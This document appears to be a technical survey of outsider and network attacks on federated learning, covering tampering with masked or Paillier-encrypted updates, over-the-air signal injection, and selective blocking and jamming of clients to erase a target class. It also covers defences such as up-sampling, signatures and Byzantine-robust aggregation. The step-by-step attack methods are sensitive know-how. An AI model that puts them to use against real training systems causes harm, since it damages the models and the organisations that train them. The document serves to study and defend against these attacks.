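Encryption hides a message's contents, but the receiver can't necessarily tell whether someone has changed them. Secure web connections both encrypt and authenticate data. Some methods that hide updates from the aggregator provide only secrecy. An attacker can also easily alter the hidden updates in a controlled way, because these methods must let the aggregator add values it cannot read.

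Secure aggregation often does this with additive masks, which are random numbers that cancel in the total. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each pair of clients agrees on a mask that one adds and the other subtracts. The arithmetic is modulo a fixed number R, so only the remainder after division by R counts.

Let R be 100, and suppose client A has the value 12, client B has 20, and their mask is 70. A sends 12 + 70 = 82. B sends 20 − 70 = −50, which is 50 modulo 100. The aggregator adds 82 and 50 to get 132, or 32 modulo 100, which is the correct total. If an outsider adds 5 to A's message, turning 82 into 87, the total becomes 37. The outsider has raised the total by exactly 5 without learning A's value, the mask or the total itself.

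*Papaya* (2021) describes a system in which a trusted party adds up the masks and the aggregator subtracts their sum. An outsider's addition z would also remain in the result here, since Σ(v + m) + z − Σm = Σv + z, where v stands for the clients' values and m for their masks.

To choose a useful z, the attacker would need to know how the clients convert their updates into whole numbers before masking them. Clipping by the clients would not limit z, because they clip before masking and the attacker alters the message afterwards. The aggregator can't identify the altered message, because every masked value looks random. The attack fails if the masked messages travel over authenticated channels, and the 2016 protocol assumes secure channels between all parties.

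Additively homomorphic encryption has the same weakness. In the Paillier scheme, for example, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. Anyone can encrypt a number with the public key, so an outsider can add to a message they cannot read. *Complex domain approach for reversible data hiding and homomorphic encryption* (Megías, 2026) analyses this attack on data from smart meters and other sensors. The paper doesn't cover model training, but the arithmetic would be the same for an update encrypted this way.

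One of the schemes that Megías examines packs a meter reading and a secret check value into a single number before encryption. The two occupy separate digits, so an outsider can change the reading without changing the check value. For example, if a reading of 300 carries the check value 7, an outsider can add 50 to the reading, and the receiver will accept 350 because the check value is still 7. The outsider can also alter a partial total this way, biasing the sum of hundreds of sensors' readings with one change.

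Megías proposes multiplying the reading and the check value, as a pair, by a secret complex number that changes every round. This mixes the two, so an outsider who alters the message without knowing the secret will almost certainly spoil the check value. But all the sensors share the secret. In one case in the analysis, an attacker steals it from a compromised sensor and uses it to alter the traffic of an uncompromised one, keeping the check value correct so that the false reading gets through.

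Megías argues that this is still an improvement, because a network attacker must first break into a device. Protecting all clients' messages with one shared secret would create the same risk in federated learning, since a single compromised client could expose the rest. Megías also suggests optionally adding an authentication code for each sensor. Intermediate nodes legitimately change the encrypted data when they add it up, so they would have to check each code before combining the messages.

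### The interception test in SecureDrive-FL

In *SecureDrive-FL*, Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) tested interception on a model that recognises distracted drivers. They describe a passive attacker, who stores the traffic and tries to recover training data from it, and an active attacker, who replaces clients' updates before forwarding them.

The system adds noise during training to protect privacy (DP-SGD). It encrypts the largest components of each update homomorphically and sends the smaller ones unencrypted. The aggregator monitors the model's loss on clean data and discards a round if the loss is more than three standard deviations from its running average.

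The experiment ran six simulated clients on one computer for 120 rounds. The model had to distinguish ten kinds of behaviour, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy (%), averaged over three runs.

| Configuration | No attack | Interception |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.8 | 10.4 |
| FedProx, which keeps local models close to the global one | 95.0 | 10.4 |
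| DP-SGD | 80.0 | 10.4 |
| Encryption of large components only | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Encryption of the whole update | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| BatchCrypt, which encrypts updates in batches | 95.0 | 86.6 |
| SecureDrive-FL | 82.2 | 78.2 |
| Trimmed mean, no encryption | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Krum, no encryption | 84.4 | 92.8 |

The first row shows that altered updates can ruin a model trained with plain averaging. Gül and colleagues also conclude that encrypting the sensitive components removes the opportunity for interception, but this is much less certain. In their formula, the active attacker encrypts a crafted update with the public key. Keeping updates secret can't prevent that, so if the simulated attacker did it, something else must have preserved the model's accuracy. The loss check may have done so, but only the clients hold decryption keys in the paper's algorithm, so it is unclear how the aggregator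 would calculate the loss.

The selective scheme may also have encrypted very little. The paper's settings give a threshold of about 1.45, and a single parameter of an image classifier would rarely change by that much in one round.

Trimmed mean and Krum did well without encryption. Both can reject a minority of outlying updates, so the attack may have altered only a few updates or made them easy to recognise. Gül and colleagues mention scaling and replacement as possible manipulations, but don't specify which they used or how many clients it affected. Krum's accuracy was 8.4 points higher under attack than without one, although Gül and colleagues report a standard deviation below 1.5 points between runs. An attack shouldn't improve a model, so the smaller differences in the table don't mean much.

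Even a working loss check could miss a well-made backdoor. An outsider who only wants to stop training could also trigger the check in every round, so the aggregator would keep discarding the result.

### Adding to a sum of radio signals

In over-the-air computation, an outsider can change the sum of the clients' updates without intercepting any message. Clients normally take turns or use separate frequencies, but here they all transmit at once on the same frequency. Their radio waves add up in the air, and the aggregator receives the sum. This saves time and bandwidth when there are many clients, but any signal an outsider transmits at that moment is added to the sum too.

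Nordlund, Chen and Larsson (2023), in *Detecting Active Attacks in Over-the-Air Computation using Dummy Samples*, model an external transmitter of this kind. Their subject is over-the-air computation in general, not only model training. In slightly simplified notation, the aggregator obtains

(1 / K) · Σₖ xₖ + (h / a) · b + noise

where K is the number of clients, xₖ is the value from client k, b is the attacker's signal and h is the strength with which it reaches the aggregator. The clients adjust their transmissions by a common factor a, so that each one counts equally.

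The client with the weakest connection limits a, which gives an attacker close to the aggregator an advantage. If all clients send values of similar size and the attacker has the same maximum power, the attacker can have as much influence as h / h_min clients, where h is the strength of the attacker's connection and h_min is that of the weakest client's. Suppose received power falls with the fourth power of distance. A signal sent from 10 metres away then has 100 times the amplitude on arrival of one sent from 100 metres away, so one nearby transmitter could count for as much as 100 clients. This estimate ignores fading, the random variation in signal strength. Adding a particular amount is much harder than adding random interference, because the attacker must also know h and a and keep in time with the clients.

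The aggregator never receives the individual updates, so it can't look for a false one. *Over-the-Air Computation for Distributed Systems* (2022) warns that any perturbation directly affects the model update and that the server can't detect it. *Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access* (2025) makes the same point about malicious participants, whose contributions are hidden in the total.

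Nordlund and colleagues propose a way to detect the interference. Each client adds some zeros to its data and then scrambles everything with a secret transformation shared with the aggregator. An outsider can't tell where the zeros are. When the aggregator reverses the transformation, the attacker's signal spreads across all positions, including those that should contain only noise. In simulations with 100 clients and one attacker, this worked better than giving each client independent random dummy values, especially when there were few dummies. The method doesn't recover the correct sum, and an insider would know the secret.

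Sifaou and Li (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning via Over-The-Air Computation*, randomly divide the clients into groups that transmit at different times. The aggregator receives the sum of each group's updates and applies a robust rule to these sums. They designed this for malicious clients, each of which belongs to one group. An external transmitter could interfere with every group, which would leave the aggregator without a majority of uncorrupted sums.

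## What an outsider can do when the traffic is encrypted

Encryption with proper authentication stops an outsider from reading, changing or replaying updates. It doesn't hide which clients are sending them, and it can't guarantee that they arrive. Severi and colleagues, in the first study of network-level attackers in federated learning, asked how much damage an attacker could do by watching who takes part and blocking some of the messages. Their attacker wants the finished model to fail on one class of inputs, such as one handwritten digit, but still work on the rest. The attacker works out which clients' updates train the model on that class and blocks those updates.

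### Why it matters whom the attacker blocks

Suppose m clients train in a round, the attacker blocks b of them, and the aggregator averages whatever arrives. Write Δ̄_blocked for the average update of the blocked clients and Δ̄_rest for the average of the others. Compared with a round in which every update arrives, blocking shifts the new global model by

η · (b / m) · (Δ̄_rest − Δ̄_blocked)

If the two groups send similar updates on average, the shift is close to zero. This explains why federated learning usually copes well with clients that drop out at random. In *Keep It Simple* (2023), accuracy fell by less than 4% when a client randomly failed to upload its model. Failures to download the global model did more harm, and an outsider can block downloads too. The shift is large when the missing clients have data that the others lack. *MimiC* (2023) gives an example in which only the clients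 that drop out have data on two of the classes.

The formula also shows that the attacker can only remove honest updates. They can therefore prevent the model from learning a class, but they can't steer it to parameters of their choice, as they could with model replacement. Because no false update reaches the aggregator, an attack model that covers only false updates leaves out this attack.

### Finding the clients to block

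The method of Severi and colleagues needs some examples of the target class, which the attacker collects in advance. It then works as follows.

1. The attacker joins the federation as a client and receives the global model after every round.
2. From the network traffic, they note which clients took part in the round.
3. They measure how far the round reduced the model's loss on the target examples D: Lₜ = ℓ(wₜ, D) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, D).
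4. They credit Lₜ to every client that took part.
5. They average each client's credits over all the rounds in which it appeared.
6. After a waiting period, they block the clients with the highest averages, and they can update the ranking after each further round.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.3 in a round with clients A and B, rises by 0.1 in a round with B and C, and falls by 0.4 in a round with A and C. The average fall is 0.35 over A's rounds, 0.10 over B's and 0.15 over C's, so the attacker blocks A.

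If the traffic were unencrypted, the attacker could test each client's update separately and would need to see a client only once or a few times. With encryption, they must judge all the clients in a round by one number. In a typical set-up of the experiments, 15 of 60 clients held the target class and the aggregator picked 10 clients per round. An average round therefore included two or three clients that held the class, but all ten got the same credit. A round with no such clients would be very informative because it would rule out ten clients at once, but only about 4% of rounds are like this (the paper's approximation gives 5.6%).

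The table shows how many of the 15 relevant clients were among the attacker's top 15, averaged over four runs. The last column gives the number expected from random guessing.

| Dataset | Traffic | Round 10 | Round 30 | Round 70 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Unencrypted | 9.5 | 14.25 | 14 | 2.25 |
| EMNIST | Encrypted | 4 | 4.75 | 7 | 2.25 |
| FashionMNIST | Unencrypted | 12 | 14.75 | 15 | 3.75 |
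| FashionMNIST | Encrypted | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 3.75 |
| DBPedia | Unencrypted | 13.25 | 15 | 15 | 3.75 |
| DBPedia | Encrypted | 7 | 10 | 11.75 | 3.75 |

The attack found fewer clients on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, than on the other two datasets. Severi and colleagues suggest that the classes in those two are more distinct, so in rounds without a relevant client the model partly forgets the target class and the loss jumps. Another, simpler reason may be that the EMNIST federation had 100 clients instead of 60, so after 30 rounds each client had appeared only three times on average, compared with five in the others.

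### How much accuracy the attack removes

All three federations used plain averaging. Clients trained for 100 rounds on EMNIST and, in the main experiment, for 200 rounds on FashionMNIST (clothing pictures) and DBPedia (encyclopedia articles in 14 categories). The target class made up at least half of the data on the 15 clients that held it. When the traffic was encrypted, the attacker watched it for 30 rounds before blocking any clients. The table shows the final accuracy (%) on the target class.

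| Dataset | No blocking | 5 random clients | 5 top scorers | 10 top scorers | 15 top scorers | 15 random clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80 | 82 | 78 | 76 | 71 | 82 |
| FashionMNIST | 55 | 53 | 38 | 13 | 1 | 50 |
| DBPedia | 53 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

On DBPedia, blocking five clients cut accuracy on the target class from 53% to 6%, although the attacker couldn't be sure that all five held data from that class. Accuracy also fell to 6% when the attacker knew five of the relevant clients from the start and blocked them throughout. On EMNIST, the same attack barely worked.

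The paper's introduction gives a different example, in which blocking five clients cut accuracy from 87% to 17%. This result comes from a 300-round DBPedia run with another target class and unencrypted traffic. The same attack under encryption cut accuracy to 22%, so it still works, but this example is one of the most favourable to the attacker. For two of the three FashionMNIST classes tested, blocking five clients under encryption lowered accuracy by five points or less.

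The operator might not notice the attack. In a 300-round DBPedia run, accuracy on the target class fell from 54% to 12%, but overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 91% because the class was one of 14. The missing updates don't stand out either. Blocking five of 60 clients removes an average of 8% of the updates in each round (0.8 of ten), and Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, expect 5% or more of phones to drop out of a round anyway.

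Severi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see only some of the clients. On FashionMNIST, an attacker who saw 20 of the 60 clients and blocked ten reduced target accuracy by about 44% of its original value, compared with about 76% for an attacker who saw all 60 and blocked ten. With partial visibility, accuracy fell further when the visible group was more likely to include relevant clients, a likelihood the experiment controlled with a parameter.

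Later work on decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of using an aggregator, also found that the choice of target matters. In *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (2023), an attacker who jammed carefully chosen radio links lowered accuracy and slowed training, while random jamming did neither. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), jamming the best-performing vehicles first worked better than random jamming. Cutting every link, which is the most that blocking can do in such a system, still let each vehicle train on its own data. It reduced average accuracy from 80% to 68%, and the worst vehicle's from 70% to 47%.

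### The attacker needs a foot inside

The attacker in the encrypted experiments controls part of the network and also an enrolled client, which gives them the global model, so they aren't a pure outsider. The client doesn't have to send anything false, so inspecting its updates wouldn't expose it. Strict control of enrolment would still make the attack harder.

One client may not receive enough of the global models for the attack to work. Severi and colleagues assume that the aggregator sends every new global model to all clients, but in a typical training loop, only the clients selected for a round download the model. To score a round, the attacker needs the models from before and after it, so their client would have to be selected twice in a row. With 10 of 60 clients selected at random, this happens for one round in 36. The attacker could enrol more clients or spread the credit for a change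 over several rounds, though spreading the credit would blur the scores further.

The scoring method also depends on how often clients take part. Severi and colleagues describe their setting as cross-device, but in 200 rounds each of their 60 clients took part about 33 times. According to Kairouz and colleagues, a phone is likely to take part only once in a training task, which leaves nothing to average. In a federation of ten hospitals, all ten may take part in every round, and then they all get the same score. An attacker could presumably create differences by blocking different hospitals in different rounds and watching the loss, but this would be somewhat less stealthy. The method as published best fits a case between these two, such as a few dozen organisations or sensors that take turns. Attackers who already know where the relevant clients are could skip the scoring.

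### What else participation lists reveal

Averaging is a crude way to separate the clients' contributions. If each client in the example with A, B and C has a fixed effect on the loss and the effects add up, then A + B = 0.3, B + C = −0.1 and A + C = 0.4, which gives A = 0.4, B = −0.1 and C = 0. In the averages, B and C appeared to contribute progress that was entirely due to A. Real effects change from round to round, so an attacker would need more rounds than clients and would look for the best fit instead of an exact solution.

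Privacy researchers have developed this idea, mostly with a curious aggregator in mind. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) ranked clients by the quality of their data without seeing any individual update. A client gains a point when a round it joins improves the model more than the previous round did. It loses a point when the next round improves the model more, and another when its own round makes the model worse. These rules ranked clients much better than chance, though less well with 100 clients than with five.

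In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) solve a system of equations like the one above for a few features of each client's update. They use the global models and the list of participants in each round to infer whether a client's training data contain a particular record, or whether the client is poisoning the model. They point out that both the aggregator and a participating client could do this. An attacker like the one in Severi and colleagues' experiments has the same information, so better ways of choosing which clients to block seem likely. Severi and colleagues suggest group testing, a technique for finding infected people from pooled samples, as one possible source.

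Keeping the participant lists secret would help, but they can leak indirectly. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) reconstructs exactly who took part in which round, for up to thousands of participants, from the combined updates and summary statistics on how often each user participated. An aggregator could also choose clients to limit what the lists reveal. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) proposes selection rules under which a curious server can recover at best the sum of several users' models. Such rules might also force an attacker who blocks traffic to treat everyone in a group alike.

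Pejó and colleagues list several other remedies. Every client could take part in every round, which would require considerably more communication. The aggregator could send the new model only to the clients selected for the next round, or add noise to the updates. Clients could also send their updates through a mixnet, a network of relays that shuffles messages to hide who sent them. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) builds a mixnet for decentralised federated learning in which the participants act as relays. In its experiments, a passive observer who tried to link messages to senders did no better than chance. This result does not cover relays that drop messages.

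### Watching and blocking over the radio

Severi and colleagues simulated the federation and assumed what the attacker could see of the network. Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, tested on a real 5G cell how much an outsider can learn from the radio signal. The phone network encrypts the updates, but the base station announces without encryption which device may send or receive next and how much. A client in training therefore leaves a recognisable pattern of a large download, a quiet period while it computes, and then a large upload. Devices change their temporary identifiers, but the attack matched all eight identifiers in one recording to the right three devices.

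The attack tried to identify what kind of neural network the clients were training, and it told three families apart with an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.93. When traffic belonged to none of the three, the attack still assigned 89% of it to one of them. Picking out the training clients among ordinary phones may therefore be much harder than in a cell with three devices. Padding all updates to a fixed size gave little protection, as the attack still classified about 80% of the samples correctly.

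Shuvo and colleagues then jammed selected clients. Their aggregator waited for every client's update, so jamming slowed training without reducing accuracy. With a convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition, jammed rounds averaged 243 seconds instead of 44, and the whole training took 152% longer. Final accuracy was 89.4% with the attack and 89.2% without it. When the aggregator instead applied each update as it arrived, sustained jamming greatly increased the model's loss. With a recurrent network, a type used for sequences, the loss kept rising for about 15 updates after a short burst of jamming ended, then largely recovered.

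Blocking a client's traffic excludes its data if the aggregator has a deadline, as in Severi and colleagues' experiments, and delays training if the aggregator waits. It is less clear that the attacker needs to know the type of neural network being trained. Clients in a standard federation all train the same model, so knowing its type doesn't help the attacker choose which clients to jam, though it may help in choosing how. An earlier study over Wi-Fi, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), slowed clients' connections to a third of the speed they needed. Training took 109% longer when the attacker correctly identified a convolutional network and slowed one client, but only 0.1% longer when the attacker mistook it for a recurrent network and throttled traffic accordingly.

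### Blocking at the aggregator's door

Some federations run the aggregator in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, point out that the operator still handles every message sent to the enclave and can drop encrypted updates before they arrive. In one of their examples, the aggregator selects 50 of 100 clients per round, and 30 of the 100 have pictures of trucks. If the operator keeps out 25 of those 30, the model recognises trucks poorly.

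This attacker can identify clients faster than one on the network because they can reset the enclave to an earlier state, rerun the same round without some of the clients, and compare the results. They don't need to wait for informative combinations of clients to occur by chance.

Wu and colleagues propose using several servers, each with its own enclave. The lead server can't start combining updates until enough of the others have reported which clients' updates they hold, so one operator can't drop an update unnoticed. The same arrangement might help against blocking on the network if the clients reach the servers by different paths.

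### Combining blocking with poisoning

An attacker who controls several clients can block honest updates and also send poisoned ones. Severi and colleagues tested this on EMNIST with unencrypted traffic and an aggregator that used norm clipping. Without an attack, the model recognised 80% of the target digits. This fell to 59% when the attacker blocked seven clients, to 66% when seven malicious clients sent poisoned updates, and to 40% when the attacker did both. The 40-point loss from doing both is slightly more than the sum of the separate losses, which is 35 points. One plausible reason is that fewer honest updates remain to correct the poisoned ones.

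Without clipping, poisoning alone did more damage than blocking, even when the attacker knew all the relevant clients. Severi and colleagues found blocking more effective in shorter runs of 50 rounds, since a model must be trained on some examples of a class before it can start to learn it. But the combined attack requires far more than blocking alone. It used seven malicious clients out of about 100, a much larger share than is realistic for phones by most estimates.

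### Up-sampling the clients that matter

The aggregator can use the attacker's own method. In the defence that Severi and colleagues propose, it scores the clients on examples of the threatened class, then selects the top scorers more often. With n clients, of which it favours k, each favoured client's share of the selection probability rises from 1/n to λ/n, and each other client's falls to

(n − kλ) / (n · (n − k))

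The experiments used λ = 2. If the aggregator favours 15 of 60 clients, each favoured client's share rises from 1/60 to 1/30, and each other client's share falls to 1/90.

Selecting a blocked client more often doesn't help, so the defence relies on relevant clients that the attacker has missed or left alone. Encryption helps the defence because the aggregator can usually see individual updates and the attacker can't. Secure aggregation removes this advantage because it leaves both sides with the same information. The table shows final accuracy (%) on the target class under encryption, with 15 relevant clients. The attacker blocked ten clients on EMNIST and five on each of the other two datasets, where the models were trained for 300 rounds this time.

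| Dataset and class | No attack | Blocking | Blocking, with up-sampling | Blocking, with up-sampling and secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 0 | 80 | 76 | 89 | 84 |
| EMNIST, 1 | 96 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| EMNIST, 9 | 75 | 58 | 85 | 80 |
| FashionMNIST, 0 | 47 | 39 | 71 | 70 |
| FashionMNIST, 1 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| FashionMNIST, 9 | 87 | 82 | 94 | 93 |
| DBPedia, 0 | 54 | 12 | 84 | 81 |
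| DBPedia, 1 | 87 | 22 | 97 | 96 |
| DBPedia, 9 | 60 | 12 | 94 | 91 |

With up-sampling, the model under attack did at least as well as an undefended model that was not attacked, even with secure aggregation. Too few clients held the target class even before the attack, and part of the gain probably comes from correcting that. The defence was weaker against an attacker who could read the traffic and so found more of the relevant clients. In one such case on EMNIST, blocking six of the nine relevant clients reduced accuracy from 92% to 25%, and up-sampling raised it to 76%.

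The aggregator needed clipping as well as up-sampling to defend against blocking combined with poisoning. Under encryption, accuracy on the second DBPedia class was 0% with clipping alone, 5% with up-sampling alone, and 95% with both. An insider might try to exploit up-sampling by sending helpful updates until the aggregator favours their client, and then starting to poison.

The aggregator must know which class to protect and have examples of it, which is easy for ten digits but not for every dialect or topic a keyboard model might handle. It must also recognise clients and select them again, which is generally impossible with phones. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends tracking which clients drop out at crucial stages of training, which also requires recognising them. Where clients are identifiable, such a record could expose an attacker who keeps blocking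 the same five clients.

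## Why one attack model can cover both routes

An aggregator works only with the vectors it receives. A false vector has the same effect on the result whether the client's owner or somebody on the network falsified it. A defence that tolerates any small group of wrong vectors therefore works regardless of the attacker's route. Many papers rely on this argument to describe insiders and outsiders with a single attack model, but it holds only under conditions that are easy to miss.

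### The guarantee and its proof

Let n be the number of updates that the aggregator combines in a round (earlier formulas called it m). Write xᵢ for the update that honest training on client i would have produced from the aggregator's current model, and yᵢ for the vector that arrives under client i's name. The update is false if yᵢ ≠ xᵢ. The route-agnostic attack model assumes only that at most f of the n updates are false, and it places no limits on the values of those false updates.

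A robust rule A turns the received vectors into one combined update. Its guarantee has the following form:

For all honest updates x₁, …, xₙ and all received vectors y₁, …, yₙ that differ from them in at most f places, A(y₁, …, yₙ) has property P.

Property P might be that the result stays within a certain distance of the honest average. The guarantee covers both routes because it depends only on how many entries are false in the list y₁, …, yₙ that the aggregator receives. If at most f are false, the result has property P, whether the attacker acted on a device, on the path or on both. The guarantee therefore also covers an insider and an outsider who work together, as long as they falsify at most f updates in total.

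The guarantee holds for all received vectors, so it covers an attacker who reads every honest update before choosing a false one. It also covers weaker attackers, such as an outsider who can only replay old messages or an insider who can only edit training data. Results about successful attacks don't transfer as easily, because an outsider who can't read the traffic may be unable to construct the vectors an insider used to defeat a rule in an experiment.

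Several details determine whether the proof applies to a real system:

- **Everything in the message counts.** If the aggregator weights updates by the number of examples each client reports, the guarantee has to allow for false numbers too.
- **An altered global model can produce many false updates.** The attack model covers these, but every client that trains from the wrong model counts towards f.
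- **Missing updates need a rule.** The guarantee assumes n vectors. An aggregator that averages whatever arrives has fewer when an attacker blocks messages, and the false updates may then make up a larger share.
- **One round is not the whole of training.** The guarantee limits the damage in each round, but small errors can add up. A claim about the finished model needs a further proof that training still converges, and that proof has to say whether the false updates can come from different clients in different rounds.

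The limit f is the assumption most likely to fail, because an attacker who controls one busy link may be able to falsify many updates.

### One false value among five

Suppose five clients each send a single number, and honest training gives 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The mean and the median are both 1.0. Now the fifth client's owner replaces its value with −10 before sending it. The aggregator receives

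0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, −10

The mean falls to (4.0 − 10) / 5 = −1.2. The median is still 1.0.

The fifth client could instead be honest and send 1.0, which a man-in-the-middle attacker changes to −10 in transit. The aggregator receives the same five numbers, so the mean is again −1.2 and the median 1.0. No calculation on these numbers alone could reveal which attack took place.

The median would be 1.0 whatever the fifth value was, because the two middle values of the other four are both 1.0. More generally, if fewer than half of the received values are false, the median lies between the smallest and largest unaltered values. If it were above all the unaltered values, at least half of the received values would be above them too, and all of those would be false, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, the median can't be below all the unaltered values.

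The table shows what happens as the attacker changes more of the five values to −10, starting from the end of the list.

| False values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −3.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −5.62 | −10 |

Two false values move the median slightly but leave it within the range of the honest values, while three let the attacker control it. Again, the result is the same whether the attacker owns three devices, intercepts three connections, or owns one device and intercepts two connections.

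### Failed lines and failed processors

This way of counting goes back to early work on reliable computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but some generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send any message. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. The generals stand for processors, and the traitors for processors that have failed in arbitrary ways.

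With unsigned messages, called oral messages in the paper, a solution exists only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. Coping with m traitors therefore takes at least 3m + 1 generals. A simple majority is not enough because a traitor can tell different generals different things, and the loyal ones have to work out a common version among themselves. Federated learning with an honest aggregator avoids this difficulty because one party receives all the updates and sends everyone the same model.

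"The Byzantine Generals Problem" also requires that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues suggest combining the generals' opinions by a robust method, such as a majority vote. A few traitors can then change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is clearly bad. The median, which the paper mentions as one possible voting function, protects a model parameter in much the same way.

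The basic version of the problem excludes interference with messages by assuming that every message arrives correctly, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. In their section on real systems, Lamport and colleagues drop the first assumption and allow communication lines to fail. For the unsigned algorithms, they write, a failed line between two processors is "indistinguishable from the failure of one of the processors". These algorithms therefore tolerate up to m failures in total, counting both processors and lines.

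The smallest case has a commander and three lieutenants, and tolerates one failure. The commander sends the order "attack" to all three, and each lieutenant passes on what they heard to the other two. Suppose the line to the third lieutenant fails and delivers "retreat". The third lieutenant honestly reports "retreat", so each of the other two has heard "attack" twice and "retreat" once. They would have heard the same if the line had worked and the third lieutenant had lied. In both cases, following the majority gives them the correct order.

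Lamport and colleagues add that several failed lines attached to the same processor count as only one failure. This rule doesn't help much in ordinary federated learning, where each client typically has one connection, which ends at the aggregator. Counting several altered connections as one failure would mean treating the aggregator as the failed processor, but the aggregator has to be honest. Each client with an altered connection therefore counts separately towards f.

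When messages are signed, a faulty line is no longer equivalent to a faulty processor. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, that any change to a signed message is detectable, and that anyone can check a signature. Under these assumptions, their algorithm handles any number of traitors and is "insensitive to communication line failure". A failed line has the same effect as a missing one. In the example with four generals, the third lieutenant would reject the garbled order and still receive the commander's signed order through one of the others.

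If an outsider alters a signed update, the aggregator rejects it, and the client contributes nothing to that round because it usually has nobody to relay its message. Signatures don't stop insiders from sending false updates, because insiders hold valid keys. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" makes no assumption about traitors' signatures, and even allows one traitor to forge another's.

How strong a signature has to be depends on what might go wrong. For random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues describe a simple scheme that multiplies the message by a secret odd number and keeps the remainder after division by a power of two, P. A faulty processor that lacks the secret number should produce the right signature with a probability of only 1/P. They write that signing becomes a cryptography problem if someone is deliberately trying to disrupt the system. They also recommend sequence numbers,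 because a processor that has already seen a signature can easily reproduce it. In federated learning, such numbers would help against replayed updates.

An earlier paper by the three, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), also used signatures. In a later note on it, Lamport calls those signatures a metaphor, because they needed to withstand only random failures, not an intelligent adversary. Treating accidents and attacks alike is therefore safe only if the protection was designed for attacks. A simple checksum can catch random damage to an update, but an outsider who changes the update can recalculate the checksum.

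### How recent papers use the equivalence

*FedRDF* (Mármol Campos, Gonzalez-Vidal and colleagues, 2024) states the route-agnostic model almost explicitly. Its attacker may have direct access to a device or may be a man-in-the-middle who modifies updates. In both cases, M of the K clients are compromised, with M < K/2. The paper proposes an aggregation rule that uses a Fourier transform to find the value around which the clients' parameters cluster most densely. *FLAegis*, by the same team, keeps the two routes and the limit, and adds a step that tries to remove malicious clients before aggregation.

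The experiments in both papers simulate malicious clients and don't test interception separately. This is reasonable as long as an outsider could produce the same false updates, which depends on the attack. In the simpler of *FedRDF*'s two attacks, compromised clients send random parameters. An outsider who can replace messages only needs to know the format of the update to do the same.

The other attack, min-max, requires more information. The malicious clients train honestly, share their updates and calculate the average. They then shift this average as far as they can while keeping its distance from each of their honest updates within the largest distance between any two of those updates. If the honest values for one parameter are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the largest distance is 0.2, so the attackers can move down from 1.0 only as far as 0.9. An insider has to run the training on several devices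 to get the honest updates. An outsider could read them from several connections, but only if the traffic isn't encrypted or the outsider controls a relay where the encryption ends.

*FLAegis* also includes attacks that fit one route better than the other. In label flipping, a client trains on data with the wrong labels, which an outsider can imitate only by training a model elsewhere and substituting the result. In the mimic attack, the malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. Under the paper's threat model, attackers can't see honest updates, so they couldn't carry out this attack, but an outsider who reads the traffic could. The experiment picks a new random set of malicious clients from the same 50 every round. Few insiders would repeatedly take over devices and then give them up, but an outsider might well reach different clients as traffic takes different paths.

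Other papers use one model to cover accidents as well as attacks. In *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), a fixed fraction of clients may return arbitrary updates. One test reverses the sign of an honest update to represent a malfunctioning device, and another adds a small perturbation to represent a sophisticated intruder. Shrestha and colleagues instead keep the routes apart in their threat model, and Gül and colleagues do so in their experiments, which include a separate attack by two compromised clients out of six.

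Jung's textbook *Federated Learning* (2026) takes the point of view of the device that receives the parameters. It has no central aggregator in its basic set-up. Each device trains its own model and exchanges parameters with its neighbours. In each step, device i looks for parameters w that make the following sum as small as possible:

Lᵢ(w) + α · dᵢ · ‖w − w̄ᵢ‖²

Here Lᵢ is the loss on the device's own data, w̄ᵢ is a weighted average of the parameters received from its neighbours, dᵢ is the sum of the weights, and α sets how strongly the neighbours influence the result. The device typically controls only its own loss function, and an attacker may have perturbed any of the parameters the device receives.

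Jung defines each kind of poisoning by its route. In model poisoning, the attacker controls communication links and changes the parameters sent over them. In data poisoning, the attacker has access to the datasets on some devices. In the usual terminology, a client that rewrites its own update also commits model poisoning. The defence does not depend on Jung's distinction. It assumes that an attacker has perturbed up to a fraction η of the parameters received from the neighbours, and it limits the influence of extreme values.

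Clipping the five earlier values to the range from 0.9 to 1.1 would turn −10 into 0.9 and give an average of 0.98. Dropping −10 instead would give an average of 1.0. Neither calculation depends on whether the neighbour or the link was at fault.

Without a central aggregator, it is harder to say which devices count as compromised. Jung gives the example of three devices in a chain. If an attacker poisons the data on the first device, that device's parameters change in one step, the second's in the next, and the third's in the step after that. The second device follows its instructions correctly but still passes on parameters affected by the attack. A limit on the number of compromised devices therefore doesn't limit how many devices eventually send affected parameters.

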